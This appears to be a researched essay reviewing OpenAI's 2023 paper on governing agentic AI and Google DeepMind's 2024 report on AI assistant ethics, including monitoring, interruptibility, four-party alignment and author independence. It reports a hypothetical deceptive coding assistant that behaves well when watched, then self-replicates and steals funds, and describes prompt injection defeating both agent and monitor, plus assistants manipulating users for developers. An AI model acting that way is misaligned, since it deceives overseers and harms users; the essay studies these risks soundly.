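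In automatic monitoring, a second AI system reads all this. The deployer is the natural party to run the monitor because it has access to the agent's records, but a user could also set one up. Shavit considered this in many ways the most promising of the seven practices. The main difficulty is that the agent and the monitor may fail together. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. If the monitor reads the same material, it may follow the instructions too, and then nobody will receive a warning.

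Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model to check everything an agent writes could at least double the cost of running the agent. A smaller monitor would be cheaper but might miss things. Deployers that compete on price therefore have a reason to do less monitoring. Users may also object to a company keeping records of their sessions. An audience member at Shavit's talk suggested letting users tick a box to have another company's model check the answer. Shavit liked the idea because independent checkers are more likely to spot errors. The two models would be less likely to fail in the same way, but the user's data would go to a second company.

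Unlike the practices so far, which mostly protect users from their own agents, attributability is meant to protect other people. A criminal who uses an agent to run a scam has no wish to restrain it, but may hesitate if the victim can trace it. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to its user. A bank, for example, could demand the identifier before accepting a payment instruction. They thought this would probably be the deployer's job, and that it could build on the certificate authorities that already vouch for websites. The main difficulty is forgery, since the people it is most important to identify have the most to gain from faking an identity. Identifiers also don't help someone whose computer is hacked with an agent's assistance, because the victim never had a chance to ask for one. To limit surveillance,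 Shavit and colleagues want to keep identifiers optional in many situations.

Interruptibility is the ability to turn an agent off. The deployer would ensure that the user can always do this, and the developer might train the model to prioritize shutdown requests over its other goals. If the user is unwilling or unable to act, the deployer or the compute provider could step in. The hard part is stopping cleanly in the middle of a task. An agent arranging a meeting for five people may have invited only two of them when the user shuts it down. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a message beforehand, to be sent automatically if it is shut down, telling those two that the meeting may not happen. More complex tasks need more complex fallbacks, and some may require another agent to carry them out.

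Any agents that the first one has started must stop too. A compute provider can't help unless it has some idea of what is running on its chips, which creates another privacy problem. When someone asked Shavit whether every action needs a way to reverse it, he replied that some actions can't be undone. He said designers should ask, for each action they allow, what would happen if the agent never did anything again.

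The seven practices mainly address cases where a single agent causes harm that an identifiable party could have prevented. Shavit and colleagues recognise that other harms come from many agents at once. In one example, a company's loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle the failures. If a shared fault makes all the chatbots fail at once, the employees have a hundred times their usual workload, and loan approvals stop. Because the fault is rare, an employee who worried about this beforehand would have struggled to justify the cost of extra staff. Shavit and colleagues also discuss job losses and races between firms to adopt unreliable agents. They propose no equivalent list of practices for these problems, which they expect will need action across industry and society.

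### What the wording commits OpenAI to

The authors' choice of verbs shows how firmly they put each proposal.

| Practice | Who would mainly act | Wording of a main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Task suitability | Deployer or user | They "should thoroughly assess" the system |
| Limits and approval | Deployer | It "may be prudent" to keep agents from controlling weapons |
| Default behaviour | Developer | Developers "could" reduce accidents by shaping defaults |
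| Legibility | Deployer | A ledger of actions "may be particularly important" |
| Automatic monitoring | Deployer or user | They "can set up" a second AI system |
| Attributability | Probably the deployer | "One idea" is a unique identifier |
| Interruptibility | Deployer | Deployers "could be required" to provide a shutdown |

The table's clearest instruction is for deployers and users to assess the system thoroughly. OpenAI is often a deployer, so this would apply to the company, but the paper doesn't say that OpenAI will do it. The paper also says that in some cases agents "should" be prevented from taking certain actions at all, but it doesn't settle which actions. Most of the other proposals are only possibilities. The paper therefore gave readers very little they could use to check, a year later, whether OpenAI had followed it.

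The exception is the footnote about Preparedness, in which Shavit and colleagues write that OpenAI "has committed" to the tests for propaganda and cyberattack abilities that the main text only suggests. The note links to OpenAI's update for the UK AI Safety Summit, which announced a team to track risks including cybersecurity and persuasion. Four days after the grant call that accompanied the agents paper, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (Beta), which set out "procedural commitments", including creating a Safety Advisory Group. So the company was willing to make definite promises that month, but it made most of them outside the agents paper.

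The part of the footnote about propaganda was short-lived. In a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated under its framework. Two months later the company revised the framework. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tracks three kinds of capability, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations into misuse.

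Those rules and investigations may well do more against propaganda than a laboratory test would, but they are not the tests of what a model can do that the footnote promised. Testing for cyberattacks stayed in the framework. The footnote had no end date, so people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI broke the promise or kept it for a while and then changed its policy. OpenAI later included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

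Shavit and colleagues call the practices "insufficient for fully mitigating the risks from present day AI systems", and say that catastrophic risks from more advanced AI would need further measures. For example, none of the seven practices covers protecting an agent from attackers who try to hijack it, although they expect this to be a significant challenge. They also decline to recommend how society should structure accountability, and hope to start a discussion without "anchoring or biasing" it.

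### The case for caution and the case against it

Much of this caution was reasonable in 2023. Developers could not reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training, so they could not guarantee that behaviour to deployers. Nobody knew how much testing was enough. A detailed standard would have involved a lot of guesswork, and people might have kept following it after agents had changed. Shavit expected society to revisit the practices repeatedly as the systems became more capable.

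OpenAI also had a conflict of interest. It sells models to the deployers and users with whom it would share the blame, and such a company should not decide how that blame is divided. If OpenAI had recommended that users bear the loss whenever they click "approve", critics would have had good reason to suspect its motives. Several practices also trade off safety against privacy, which affects people who never use OpenAI's products. Shavit and colleagues write that AI developers cannot answer these questions alone, "nor should they".

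OpenAI could still have made promises about its own products without telling anyone else what to do. When an audience member asked about spending limits, Shavit said that, as far as he knew, no OpenAI system could then initiate a transaction without a review. He invited his colleagues to correct him, so this was not an official statement. If he was right, OpenAI was already following one of the paper's proposals, and it could have promised to continue or to announce any change.

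The caution also weakens the accountability argument. Shavit explained that comparing what each party did with what it was supposed to do "only works if everybody knows what they're supposed to do". A deployer that runs no monitor has not clearly failed to do what it was supposed to, because the paper describes monitoring only as something deployers "can" do. The paper therefore provides candidates for a baseline, and the cheesecake buyer's dispute would remain just as hard to settle until somebody turned those candidates into firm expectations.

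Shavit gave a partial answer when a researcher asked how anyone would enforce such practices. He thought they had an advantage over some other safety measures, because users have a worse experience when deployers neglect them. Customers could warn each other, perhaps through a review site for agents, and careless companies would lose business. This is plausible for approval screens and sensible defaults, but less so for attributability, which protects strangers who have no say in which agent the user buys. The paper describes how competition could also have the opposite effect. A software company that believes its rival is using an unsupervised coding agent may feel it has to do the same, even if both would rather go slowly.

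Legal scholars have since given other reasons not to wait for good practice to develop by itself. Noam Kolt, a law professor who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, compares AI agents with human agents such as employees, who also act for someone else and may know things that person doesn't. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure, including for liability. His argument supports the doubts about monitoring in OpenAI's paper, but it also suggests that a list of voluntary safeguards will not be enough.

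*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns more directly that the more people treat software as acting independently, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Shavit and colleagues partly guard against this by insisting on an accountable human entity, but they don't specify which one, and a company with good lawyers might use that uncertainty to pass the loss to a customer.

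*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that, more than two years after OpenAI's paper, the law still had no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents. It discusses proposals to hold developers liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits they gained unjustly at other people's expense. The unsettled law gives some support to OpenAI's refusal in 2023 to prescribe a liability rule. It is a much weaker excuse for the lack of promises about OpenAI's own agents, which the company could have made without waiting for the courts.

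### The grant programme

OpenAI funded work on the paper's open questions through short grants of up to $100,000, which it announced alongside the paper. OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) invited applications from 14 December 2023 and gave applicants 37 days, over the winter holidays. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February 2024 and might also give them free use of its models. Anyone could apply, although OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, non-profit organisations and independent researchers. The grants did not cover commercial products.

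The call listed seven areas of interest, one for each practice. Under task suitability, OpenAI asked how people could tell whether an agent was reliable enough for critical work. Under interruptibility, it asked how to preserve a graceful fallback when someone stops an agent partway through a sequence of actions. Applicants could also study indirect effects such as job losses and correlated failures. OpenAI wanted results that could influence the development of agents soon, for example within 12 months, and one of its criteria was "alignment with our mission". A short grant suits a test of approval screens better than it suits slower work, such as a study of how courts treat agents. A researcher who doubted that OpenAI should be building agents at all might also reasonably have wondered how the mission criterion applied.

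There appears to be no public list of the recipients. In April 2024, Shavit said that OpenAI had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants to various folks" and was looking forward to the results, but he did not name them. The call does not give the total budget or the number of awards.

Researchers usually thank their funders, but the acknowledgements of three later papers on related subjects don't identify a recipient. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions OpenAI money from a Superalignment grant, which belonged to a separate programme for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The two programmes are easily confused because OpenAI advertised them at about the same time, and IBTimes UK described both in one article, *OpenAI Says It Will Pay Researchers To Make Superintelligent AI Systems Safe*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the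 safety features of agents already on the market, credits the MATS research programme with paying stipends to two of its authors. Kolt thanks many individuals and institutions in his opening note but doesn't mention an OpenAI grant. Three papers are a very small sample, and some grantees may have published under titles unrelated to agents, or not published at all.

Without the recipients' names, it is hard to judge what the programme achieved. Readers also can't tell whether someone who later praised or criticised OpenAI's agents had received one of these grants, unless that person disclosed it, which makes Abdalla and Abdalla's concern about company money harder to assess. OpenAI has been more open about some later funding. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced a $7.5 million grant to a named fund. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported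 that the company was announcing the winners of a call for research on AI's economic and social effects, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A similar list for the 2024 grants would help researchers find what the recipients learned about the paper's open questions.

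## Google DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants

OpenAI's paper on agents is mostly about who should have prevented a loss. Four months later, Gabriel and colleagues asked the broader question of whose interests an assistant should serve. Many of the harms they discuss can happen even when an assistant carries out every instruction correctly. For example, it can leave its user lonelier or give its user an advantage over people who don't have an assistant.

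### How the authors worked

Iason Gabriel and Arianna Manzini of Google DeepMind led the project with Geoff Keeling of Google Research, and the three share equal credit. Mixed groups of specialists wrote the chapters, and outside experts commented on the work. Products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had only appeared in late 2023, so there were few studies of people using an advanced assistant in daily life.

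The report calls its method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technology that often doesn't exist yet, though the speculation is meant to start from the best available evidence. It is sociotechnical because it considers a technology together with the people who use it and the institutions around it. For an assistant that tutors children, this would mean asking what the model can teach, how a child comes to rely on it, and what happens in a school where only some families can afford one.

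*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues against waiting until anyone knows for sure how assistants affect people, because by then it will probably be too late to intervene effectively. The drawback of acting early is that many of the report's statements about users and society are what it calls conjectures.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that a project tied to one moment will miss some risks, so assistants need monitoring after release. It also acknowledges that subject experts wrote most of the report, which probably left blind spots. Participatory research, which involves the people a technology affects, could have found some of these. Its absence is awkward because the report argues elsewhere that the principles for assistants should come from fair public deliberation. The report could be defended as mapping problems and leaving the rules to others, but the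 choice of which problems to map also matters to people who were not consulted.

Each chapter has its own byline, which shows where the academics took part. Only two of the first ten chapters list anyone with an affiliation outside Google. Benjamin Lange, who is affiliated with both Google and an outside institution, co-wrote the chapter on definitions. Matija Franklin and Michael Klenk, both from outside Google, are among the ten people who wrote the chapter on influence. People listed only with Google wrote the other eight, which are the introduction, the two chapters on the technology, and the chapters on alignment, well-being, safety, malicious uses and anthropomorphism. Gabriel is listed on nine of the ten chapters, Keeling on eight and Manzini on six.

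The other outside authors, Josh Goldstein, Joel Lehman and Shannon Vallor, have no byline in these ten chapters, and neither does Lize Alberts, who is dual-affiliated. But the chapter on well-being cites Lehman and Alberts, among others, for the proposal that a good assistant might need something like care for its user, including respect for how that person wants to develop.

### The assistant they had in mind

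*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an assistant by its function, roughly what its designers intend it to do. It calls the assistant's freedom to plan within the user's goals "bounded autonomy". The assistant should check before doing anything unexpected, so it can propose creative methods without surprising anyone with the results.

An assistant may serve one person, a small group such as a family, or anyone who meets some condition, such as every customer who contacts a helpline. The report focuses mainly on personal assistants. It describes one that helps a scientist by summarising the literature, proposing experiments, booking laboratory time and emailing possible collaborators. A more ambitious version would pursue its user's long-term aims without waiting for a request. If the user wanted to become a better long-distance runner, it might suggest routes and take the training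 into account when the user asked about dinner.

An assistant like this would need deep access to its user's life, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says users would have to be fully confident that it had no conflicts of interest. The report also predicts that developers will have a strong incentive to collect as much personal information as they can, because it makes the product more useful. Eventually a single assistant might replace many apps and websites. People would ask it for the news instead of visiting news sites, and it would book their flights and order their groceries. The company behind it would then have some influence over what its users read and buy.

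### Four-party alignment

Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on appropriate values or instructions. Researchers had often treated it as a relation between one system and one person or group. In the chapter on alignment, Gabriel and Keeling argue that it is a "tetradic" relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society.

The report begins with how an assistant should serve its user. It could follow the user's instructions, preferences, interests or values, but these may conflict. People may not benefit from a link they click on, or even endorse the choice later, so a system trained on clicks can learn to give them things that are bad for them. But an assistant that overrules its user for the user's own good could take over that person's life. As a compromise, the report defines an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked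 to, and in the way the user expects.

Under this formula, an assistant asked for a cake recipe should provide one that works, without lecturing the user about sugar or ordering the ingredients unasked. The formula doesn't define benefit. The chapter on well-being compares three philosophical accounts: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. It doesn't choose one, but recommends that developers be open about which they use.

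An assistant that benefits its user can still be misaligned, because the user may want to hurt somebody. The report lists eight ways an assistant can be misaligned.

| Form of misalignment | Example |
|---|---|
| Favours the assistant over the user | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Favours the assistant over society | It manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
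| Favours the user over society | It lets the user dominate other people |
| Favours the developer over the user | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Favours the developer over society | It makes money for the developer while undermining valuable institutions |
| Favours society over the user | It restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
| Harms the user and helps nobody | It breaks in a way that hurts the user |
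| Harms society and helps nobody | It treats people unfairly without any gain to anyone |

The safety chapter gives a hypothetical example of an assistant that favours itself. A company trains a coding assistant on human feedback, hoping it will learn to write the features people want. Instead, it learns the goal of getting people to click "accept" on its changes. It understands that researchers will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well while they are watching. Later, it breaks into other computers, runs copies of itself and steals billions of dollars to bribe people to click. The chapter calls this deceptive alignment, because the system does well in training only to protect a different goal.

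The list contains six of the twelve ways to favour one of the four parties at the expense of another. Gabriel and Keeling explain two of the omissions. They say strong privacy protection might favour users over the developer by depriving it of valuable data, which could make the product unprofitable but wouldn't make it misaligned. A user could favour themselves over the assistant by ignoring its goals, but this doesn't matter morally if the assistant has no moral standing. They don't discuss an assistant that favours itself over its developer, although the coding assistant does this while hiding its goal.

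Leaving out the developer's losses seems right, because a company can withdraw a product that loses money, whereas a user may not know that an assistant is working against them. But the four parties are then less equal than the word "tetradic" suggests, since the developer appears in the list only as a party that might gain too much.

The framework depends heavily on the word "disproportionately", because an assistant is misaligned only if it favours someone disproportionately. This leaves room for developers to earn something and for society to restrict users somewhat. The report says intuition will often be enough to recognise a violation. For harder cases, it appeals to principles that people with different moral views could accept after a fair process, such as public deliberation or asking which principles people would choose in a hypothetical situation. It acknowledges that developers'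 existing methods fall short of this, because companies choose many of the rules privately, and averaging the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers can drown out minority views.

Gabriel and Keeling compare their account with a popular framework in which an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think it has worked well for chatbots but object to treating it as a complete theory. They argue that it doesn't define the human interests assistants should promote, and that a person's interests can conflict, as when someone's wishes are bad for their health. They also think it has trouble with cases where helping one person harms another. If an honest answer would expose somebody else's secret, they don't think the assistant should simply weigh the benefit against the harm, because the other person may have a right to privacy. They add that justice, beauty and truth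 may matter for their own sake, and that people can always question a developer's right to decide.

That last question also applies to their own account. If nobody has held the deliberation, a developer using the four-party model has to decide alone what is disproportionate, including how much it may favour itself.

### A case: the developer's own paid service

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find somewhere to store family photographs. The assistant's developer sells storage for $10 a month, and another company offers an equally good service for $4. The assistant recommends the developer's service and doesn't mention the cheaper one. The user accepts and pays $72 a year more than necessary.

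The user asked for help and got some benefit, so the assistant meets two parts of the report's formula. It fails the third because people don't expect an assistant that acts on their behalf to steer them toward its maker. The developer gains at the user's expense, which is the fourth form of misalignment in the table. Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* mentioned much the same danger, an assistant designed to disproportionately benefit the company that makes it.

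Society has a smaller stake in one sale, but if hundreds of millions of people took the same advice, the company selling the cheaper product might go out of business, and even people who never used the assistant would have less choice. The assistant gains nothing unless its training rewarded sales. If it did, the assistant might learn to push the product in ways the developer never intended, and the developer could truthfully say it had given no such instruction.

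The verdict changes with the details of the case. If the developer's storage is the best available, the assistant can recommend it, and hiding it to look impartial would make the user worse off. If the two services are equally good and cost the same, the assistant could mention both and disclose who owns which. The case is hardest when the developer's service costs $5, works slightly better with the assistant and would be awkward to leave later. The user then gets a better service for the extra dollar but becomes more dependent on one company. The report warns about such lock-in but doesn't say how much is too much.

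A developer could test for this kind of bias without settling the philosophical questions. It could present the assistant with the same two services many times, swap their ownership labels, and see whether ownership affects the recommendation. The developer would still have to decide how much difference is acceptable and whether to publish the result, and the four-party model doesn't determine either decision.

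### Persuasion and manipulation

The chapter on influence distinguishes five ways an assistant might change what people believe or do. Rational persuasion gives reasons, for example by explaining how exercise helps the heart. Manipulation typically bypasses a person's reasoning. One example is a hypothetical fitness assistant, trained to keep people using it, that plays on a user's worries about their body and doesn't mention the risks of exercising too much. Deception aims to create a false belief. Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, as in blackmail. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's situation, as when an online casino detects likely addicts and offers them free bets just as they are about to leave.

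These categories overlap, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* doesn't claim that everything except rational persuasion is wrong. It gives the example of lines painted across German motorways that get closer together before a dangerous stretch. The pattern makes drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they slow down. It works on instinct rather than reasoning, but few drivers would object to it.

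The authors also don't think that giving reasons is always acceptable. Some choices, such as becoming a parent, change a person's values, so they can't fully know beforehand what the choice will be like. The authors cite an argument that people have a right to learn who they will become by making such choices themselves, and that even well-reasoned advice can interfere with this. But friends and relatives give such advice all the time. To justify a special restriction on assistants, one would have to show that assistants' advice is different, perhaps because one company's system could be giving it to millions of people.

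The report assesses a particular case of influence by its possible harm and by whether it respects the person's autonomy and dignity. It also suggests considering the influencer's intentions, whether the attempt succeeds, how hidden it is, who has power over whom, who gains or loses, and what people expect in that kind of relationship.

Most of these count against the hidden storage recommendation, because the developer gains, the user loses, and the user can't see why the assistant made it. The relationship matters too, since the same sales pitch is worse the more a user confides in the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that people generally accept advertising in a shop, but doubts that this carries over to an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist.

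Intention is harder to assess because the evidence for it may be only in the developer's internal documents or in how the developer trained the model, which outsiders rarely see. The report also gives no rule for combining the considerations, so two careful people could agree on all the facts and disagree about whether the assistant manipulated anyone. This is probably unavoidable for borderline cases, but a company would need more specific rules before it could test a product.

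Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The chapter focuses on influence that isn't transparent, but a footnote cites Klenk, one of the chapter's outside authors, for the view that manipulation can be open. According to the footnote, secrecy is a common feature of manipulation but not a necessary one. If Klenk is right, labels aren't a complete remedy, because a person may know that an assistant is trying to make them feel guilty about logging off and still stay.

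### Relationships and trust

People readily attribute human qualities to machines. The report's chapter on this tendency, called anthropomorphism, describes design choices that encourage it, such as giving the assistant a name, a realistic voice or an icon that makes it appear to be typing. Other cues come from the training data. The chapter cites an analysis which found that about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used data sources contain statements that would sound human coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Some human-like behaviour therefore appears unless the developer removes it.

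The effects of human-like design are also mixed for the developer. Human-like robots in healthcare can make patients too ashamed to share information the robot needs. But research on voice assistants and companion apps suggests that people who find a system human-like often trust it more and tell it more about themselves. Some users of companion chatbots feel guilty when they can't meet the chatbot's supposed needs. Much of this evidence comes from users' own accounts of earlier products, so it is good reason to look for similar effects in advanced assistants, but not to assume that most users will experience them.

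*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* starts from the values people look for in good human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and examines which features of an assistant would threaten them. It identifies four risks: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of emotional dependence, and material dependence. On this view, a relationship with an assistant is appropriate if it benefits the user, preserves their autonomy and doesn't rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

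Emotional and material dependence can occur separately. A widower who talks to an assistant every evening may depend on it emotionally while managing his own affairs, and he would suffer if the developer changed its personality. A shopkeeper may dislike her assistant but be unable to stop using it because it holds all her records and deals with her suppliers, so she would suffer if the developer raised the price.

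It is harder to say when dependence becomes unwarranted. People also depend on friends, doctors and telephones, and someone with little other company may be better off with an assistant than without one. The report recognises that loneliness makes people more likely to become attached to assistants. The people who may benefit most are therefore also at greater risk of exploitation, and a ban on companionship would deprive them of the benefit. The report's wording targets dependence that the developer exploits or that damages the rest of the user's life, which is more defensible than targeting attachment itself.

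Trust raises a related problem, because the user deals with a company as well as a machine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and trust in competence from trust in alignment. Combining these distinctions gives four questions, illustrated here with an assistant that manages a user's money.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
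| Trust in the assistant | Can it pay the right bill on time? | Does it act for the user when it chooses a savings account? |
| Trust in the developer | Can the company keep bank details secure? | Will it refrain from using them against the customer? |

A user who sees the assistant pay fifty bills correctly has good evidence for the top left box and very little for the others. The danger is that the user may extend this confidence to the other boxes. For example, a pleasant voice and a good record with bills may lead someone to accept investment advice from a company that earns a commission on it.

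*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that trust should be well calibrated, meaning that users trust the assistant and its developer as much as each deserves. It says this requires work on the assistant's design, the developer's internal practices and oversight by third parties. Third parties are needed because users can learn something about an assistant by using it, but they can't inspect a company's data handling or business plans, and an assistant that sounds trustworthy is no evidence about either.

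### When assistants compete

An assistant could pass every test so far and still make people collectively worse off. In their announcement of the report, Gabriel and colleagues describe thousands of assistants, each doing what its user wants, trying to book the same service at once and possibly crashing the system.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each can do better still by not cooperating. Suppose 100 people want a restaurant table on Saturday, and each has an assistant that can either reserve one table or hold three and cancel two at the last minute. Holding three gives the user more choice, worth 2 points, but each of the other 99 people loses 0.05 points because fewer tables are free. An assistant gains 2 points for its user by holding three, whatever the others do. But if all of them do it, each user gains 2 points and loses 99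 × 0.05 = 4.95, ending up 2.95 points worse off than if every assistant had reserved one table.

People can already book more restaurant tables than they need, but most don't bother. Assistants remove the effort that keeps this problem small. They might also make it easier to solve, since they could share their users' preferences with each other and find an arrangement that suits more people. For example, a user who doesn't mind eating at eight could leave the seven o'clock table for someone who has to catch a train.

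The solution could conflict with the definition of an assistant. Someone who wants the best table may not expect their assistant to give it up for a stranger, so a developer that made its assistant cooperate might lose customers to one that didn't. A restaurant could avoid this by setting a penalty of more than 2 points for late cancellations, which would remove the advantage of overbooking for everyone. Where no single business controls the booking system, governments or industry bodies might have to set similar rules.

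It also matters who has an assistant. Axios quoted a warning that assistants could help determine "which people are able to do what, at what time and in what order". In the restaurant example, a person without an assistant who phones on Saturday morning finds every table taken and cannot take part in whatever agreement the assistants reach.

### The evaluation gap

Most existing tests would not detect the problems described so far. Developers usually evaluate the model by itself, for example with questions that have known answers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that evaluation should also cover the interaction between an assistant and its user, and the wider system that includes other assistants, institutions and people who don't use assistants. It calls the shortage of such tests an evaluation gap.

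Researchers can test a model to see whether an assistant that offers companionship claims to have feelings. To find out whether its users see their friends less, they would need to follow those users for months, preferably with a comparison group. They would need even longer to find out whether a town's clubs and churches are losing members, and they would have trouble separating the assistant's effect from other changes.

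Even for individual users, it is easy to measure the wrong thing. The chapter on well-being mentions a study in which illness explained only 20% of the variation in the well-being people reported towards the end of life, less than one might expect. In another study, people using deliberately worsened versions of a search system succeeded as often as people using the original, because they changed how they searched to make up for the faults. A developer looking only at the success rate would have missed the problem.

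Similar adaptation could hide an assistant's effects. If users stop asking for things it does badly, their satisfaction may rise while they get less done. If the assistant gradually changes what they want, it will seem to satisfy their preferences better. The report recognises that the measures can stop working in this way and recommends that developers monitor outcomes after release.

The report also acknowledges that, in 2024, anthropomorphism was not a primary consideration when AI companies released models, and that few methods existed for evaluating its effects. The lack of evidence of harm from assistants is weak reassurance if hardly anyone has looked, but it also means that the report can't establish how common or serious most of the harms it describes are.

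Closing the gap would require cooperation from developers. Academics can test a public model, but the company holds the private records of how people use it over time. Giving researchers access to those records could reveal personal information and commercial secrets. If the company did the research itself, the records would be better protected, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of questions.

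### What the recommendations ask for

The report makes recommendations in individual chapters and in a closing list. Some of the most detailed are in the chapters on well-being, malicious uses and influence, while the chapters on the economy and the environment add advice for governments and companies. The main recommendations are grouped below by who would have to act.

| Who would act | What the authors recommend | Likely cost to a developer such as Google |
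|---|---|---|
| Developers | Measure users' long-term well-being and don't rely too much on their immediate preferences | People may use the product less |
| Developers | Let outsiders test assistants for security flaws, and be ready to disable functions quickly | Embarrassing findings and interrupted service |
| Developers | Consider limits on human-like language, personalisation, memory and frequency of use | A less useful and less engaging product |
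| Developers, users and infrastructure providers | Be transparent about carbon emissions | Disclosure of commercially sensitive information |
| Policymakers | Acquire technical expertise, support independent testing and encourage companies to report misuse | More outside scrutiny |
| Policymakers | Monitor the economic effects of assistants and help shape which kinds companies deploy | Possible restrictions on products |
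| Researchers | Study how assistants influence people and what reduces the harm | Little, unless they need company data |

None of the recommendations in the three detailed chapters commits Google to any action. The six on well-being are presented as things that developers "may want to consider", and the advice on misuse is for organisations in general. The safety chapter does mention commitments to invest in safety, but a range of developers had made these elsewhere, and the chapter cites a 2023 White House document for them.

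The three chapters don't give measurable thresholds either, so two companies could follow all their advice and sell very different products. The chapters suggest reminding people to take a break after prolonged use, but don't say after how many minutes. They suggest age restrictions backed by identity checks, but don't give a minimum age. They recommend that developers review possible misuse before releasing an assistant, but don't say what result should stop the release.

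The limits on personalisation would probably cost developers the most. When describing future assistants, the authors explain that access to a person's past choices improves the product and that developers will want as much of it as possible. In the chapter on influence, they suggest restricting personalisation and memory because an assistant that seems familiar may win more trust than it deserves. But they add that less memory would make an assistant less useful, and recommend carefully weighing the benefits and drawbacks. A developer could do this, decide in favour of more memory, and still have followed the recommendation.

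The same is true of well-being. Gabriel and Keeling predict that companies may give too much weight to what users like, at the expense of what is good for them, to create "a winning product". This is a serious criticism of the business that employs them. The well-being chapter recommends that developers distinguish short-term from long-term preferences and avoid giving too much weight to the short-term ones, but it doesn't say how much revenue a company should be willing to give up.

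Some of this vagueness is easy to defend. Researchers can't commit a company the size of Google to anything, and a number chosen in 2024 for products that barely existed might have been arbitrary. General advice can also apply to both an assistant for people with dementia and one that recommends films, though the right limit on memory probably differs between them.

But the report could have recommended a procedure without choosing the numbers. For example, each developer could be asked to publish its own threshold for unhealthy use before releasing an assistant, then report how many users exceed it. That would suit different kinds of products, and outsiders could check whether a company had done it. The report's advice on misuse comes closest to this, since outsiders can check whether an organisation has hired external testers or set up a process for disclosing flaws. It is much harder to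 check whether an organisation has taken an inclusive view of alignment.

### Reception

Google DeepMind shared the report with Axios before other outlets. Axios's article explained the four-party model clearly and quoted Gabriel, but no outside critic. Gabriel told the reporter that an assistant might give people advice they like instead of advice that is good for them, which leads to the question "How do you know what is good for a person?" That question fairly summarizes what the chapter on well-being leaves open.

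In February 2026, almost two years after the report was published, it was featured in the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a catalogue of published frameworks for classifying AI risks. The repository's summary lists 20 risks, including emotional and material dependence, undue trust, coordination failures, and assistants that manipulate users to benefit developers. It also describes the evaluation gap as a key feature. The entry describes the framework without assessing it, so it is evidence that people found the classification useful, but not that they had tested the claims behind it.

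## How free the academic authors were

Seven of the DeepMind report's 57 authors listed an affiliation outside Google, and OpenAI took advice from several professors for its paper on agents. Readers may trust both documents more because they assume an academic can say things an employee can't. Either can be independent of a company in some ways and not in others. A professor with a secure job may accept a consulting fee from the company, and an employee may choose every question in a study that her employer then refuses to publish.

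### Five kinds of independence

Calling an author independent of a company can mean any of five things: the company doesn't pay them, doesn't employ them, doesn't choose their questions, can't stop them publishing, or they can record their disagreement in the text. Pay and employment are separate because companies also pay contractors and grant recipients. Shavit, for example, was listed under Harvard on *Frontier AI Regulation* while working for OpenAI as a contractor.

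The table applies the five meanings to the three groups of academics. Its columns on authors describe only the DeepMind report, because OpenAI's paper identifies no outside authors.

| | Outside authors | Dual-affiliated authors | Acknowledged advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid them for this work? | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| Who employed them? | Universities and a think tank; one author is "Independent" | Google Research and a university, judging by the listing | Various employers, including the companies |
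| Who chose the questions? | Probably Google's lead authors, with some say for each chapter's writers | Probably the same people | The authors |
| Who could stop publication? | Google could stop the report, but probably not their separate work | Google could stop the report, and perhaps their other work there | The company |
| Could they dissent in the text? | Only if their co-authors agreed | Only if their co-authors agreed | Only if the authors agreed |

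Employment is the easiest of these to establish. Shannon Vallor, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, has said publicly that she isn't a Google employee, so Google could not dismiss her for what she wrote. Someone who has no employer and lives on short contracts may have more reason than a professor to stay on good terms with a company that could offer the next one.

A dual listing is harder to interpret because it could mean a salaried job, a studentship or a visiting post, each of which would give Google a different amount of power over the author. Advisers keep the most freedom, because they can criticise the finished report without contradicting anything they signed, but they have the least control over what it says. Not all advisers were outsiders. The people Shavit and colleagues thank include Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive who later defended the company in a dispute over its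 research.

The opening chapter of the DeepMind report lists 16 groups of questions, from what an assistant is to how anyone could be confident that one is safe. The chapter's only named authors are Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling, all of Google. This suggests that employees set the overall agenda, although they may have written the list after each chapter's writers had decided what to cover.

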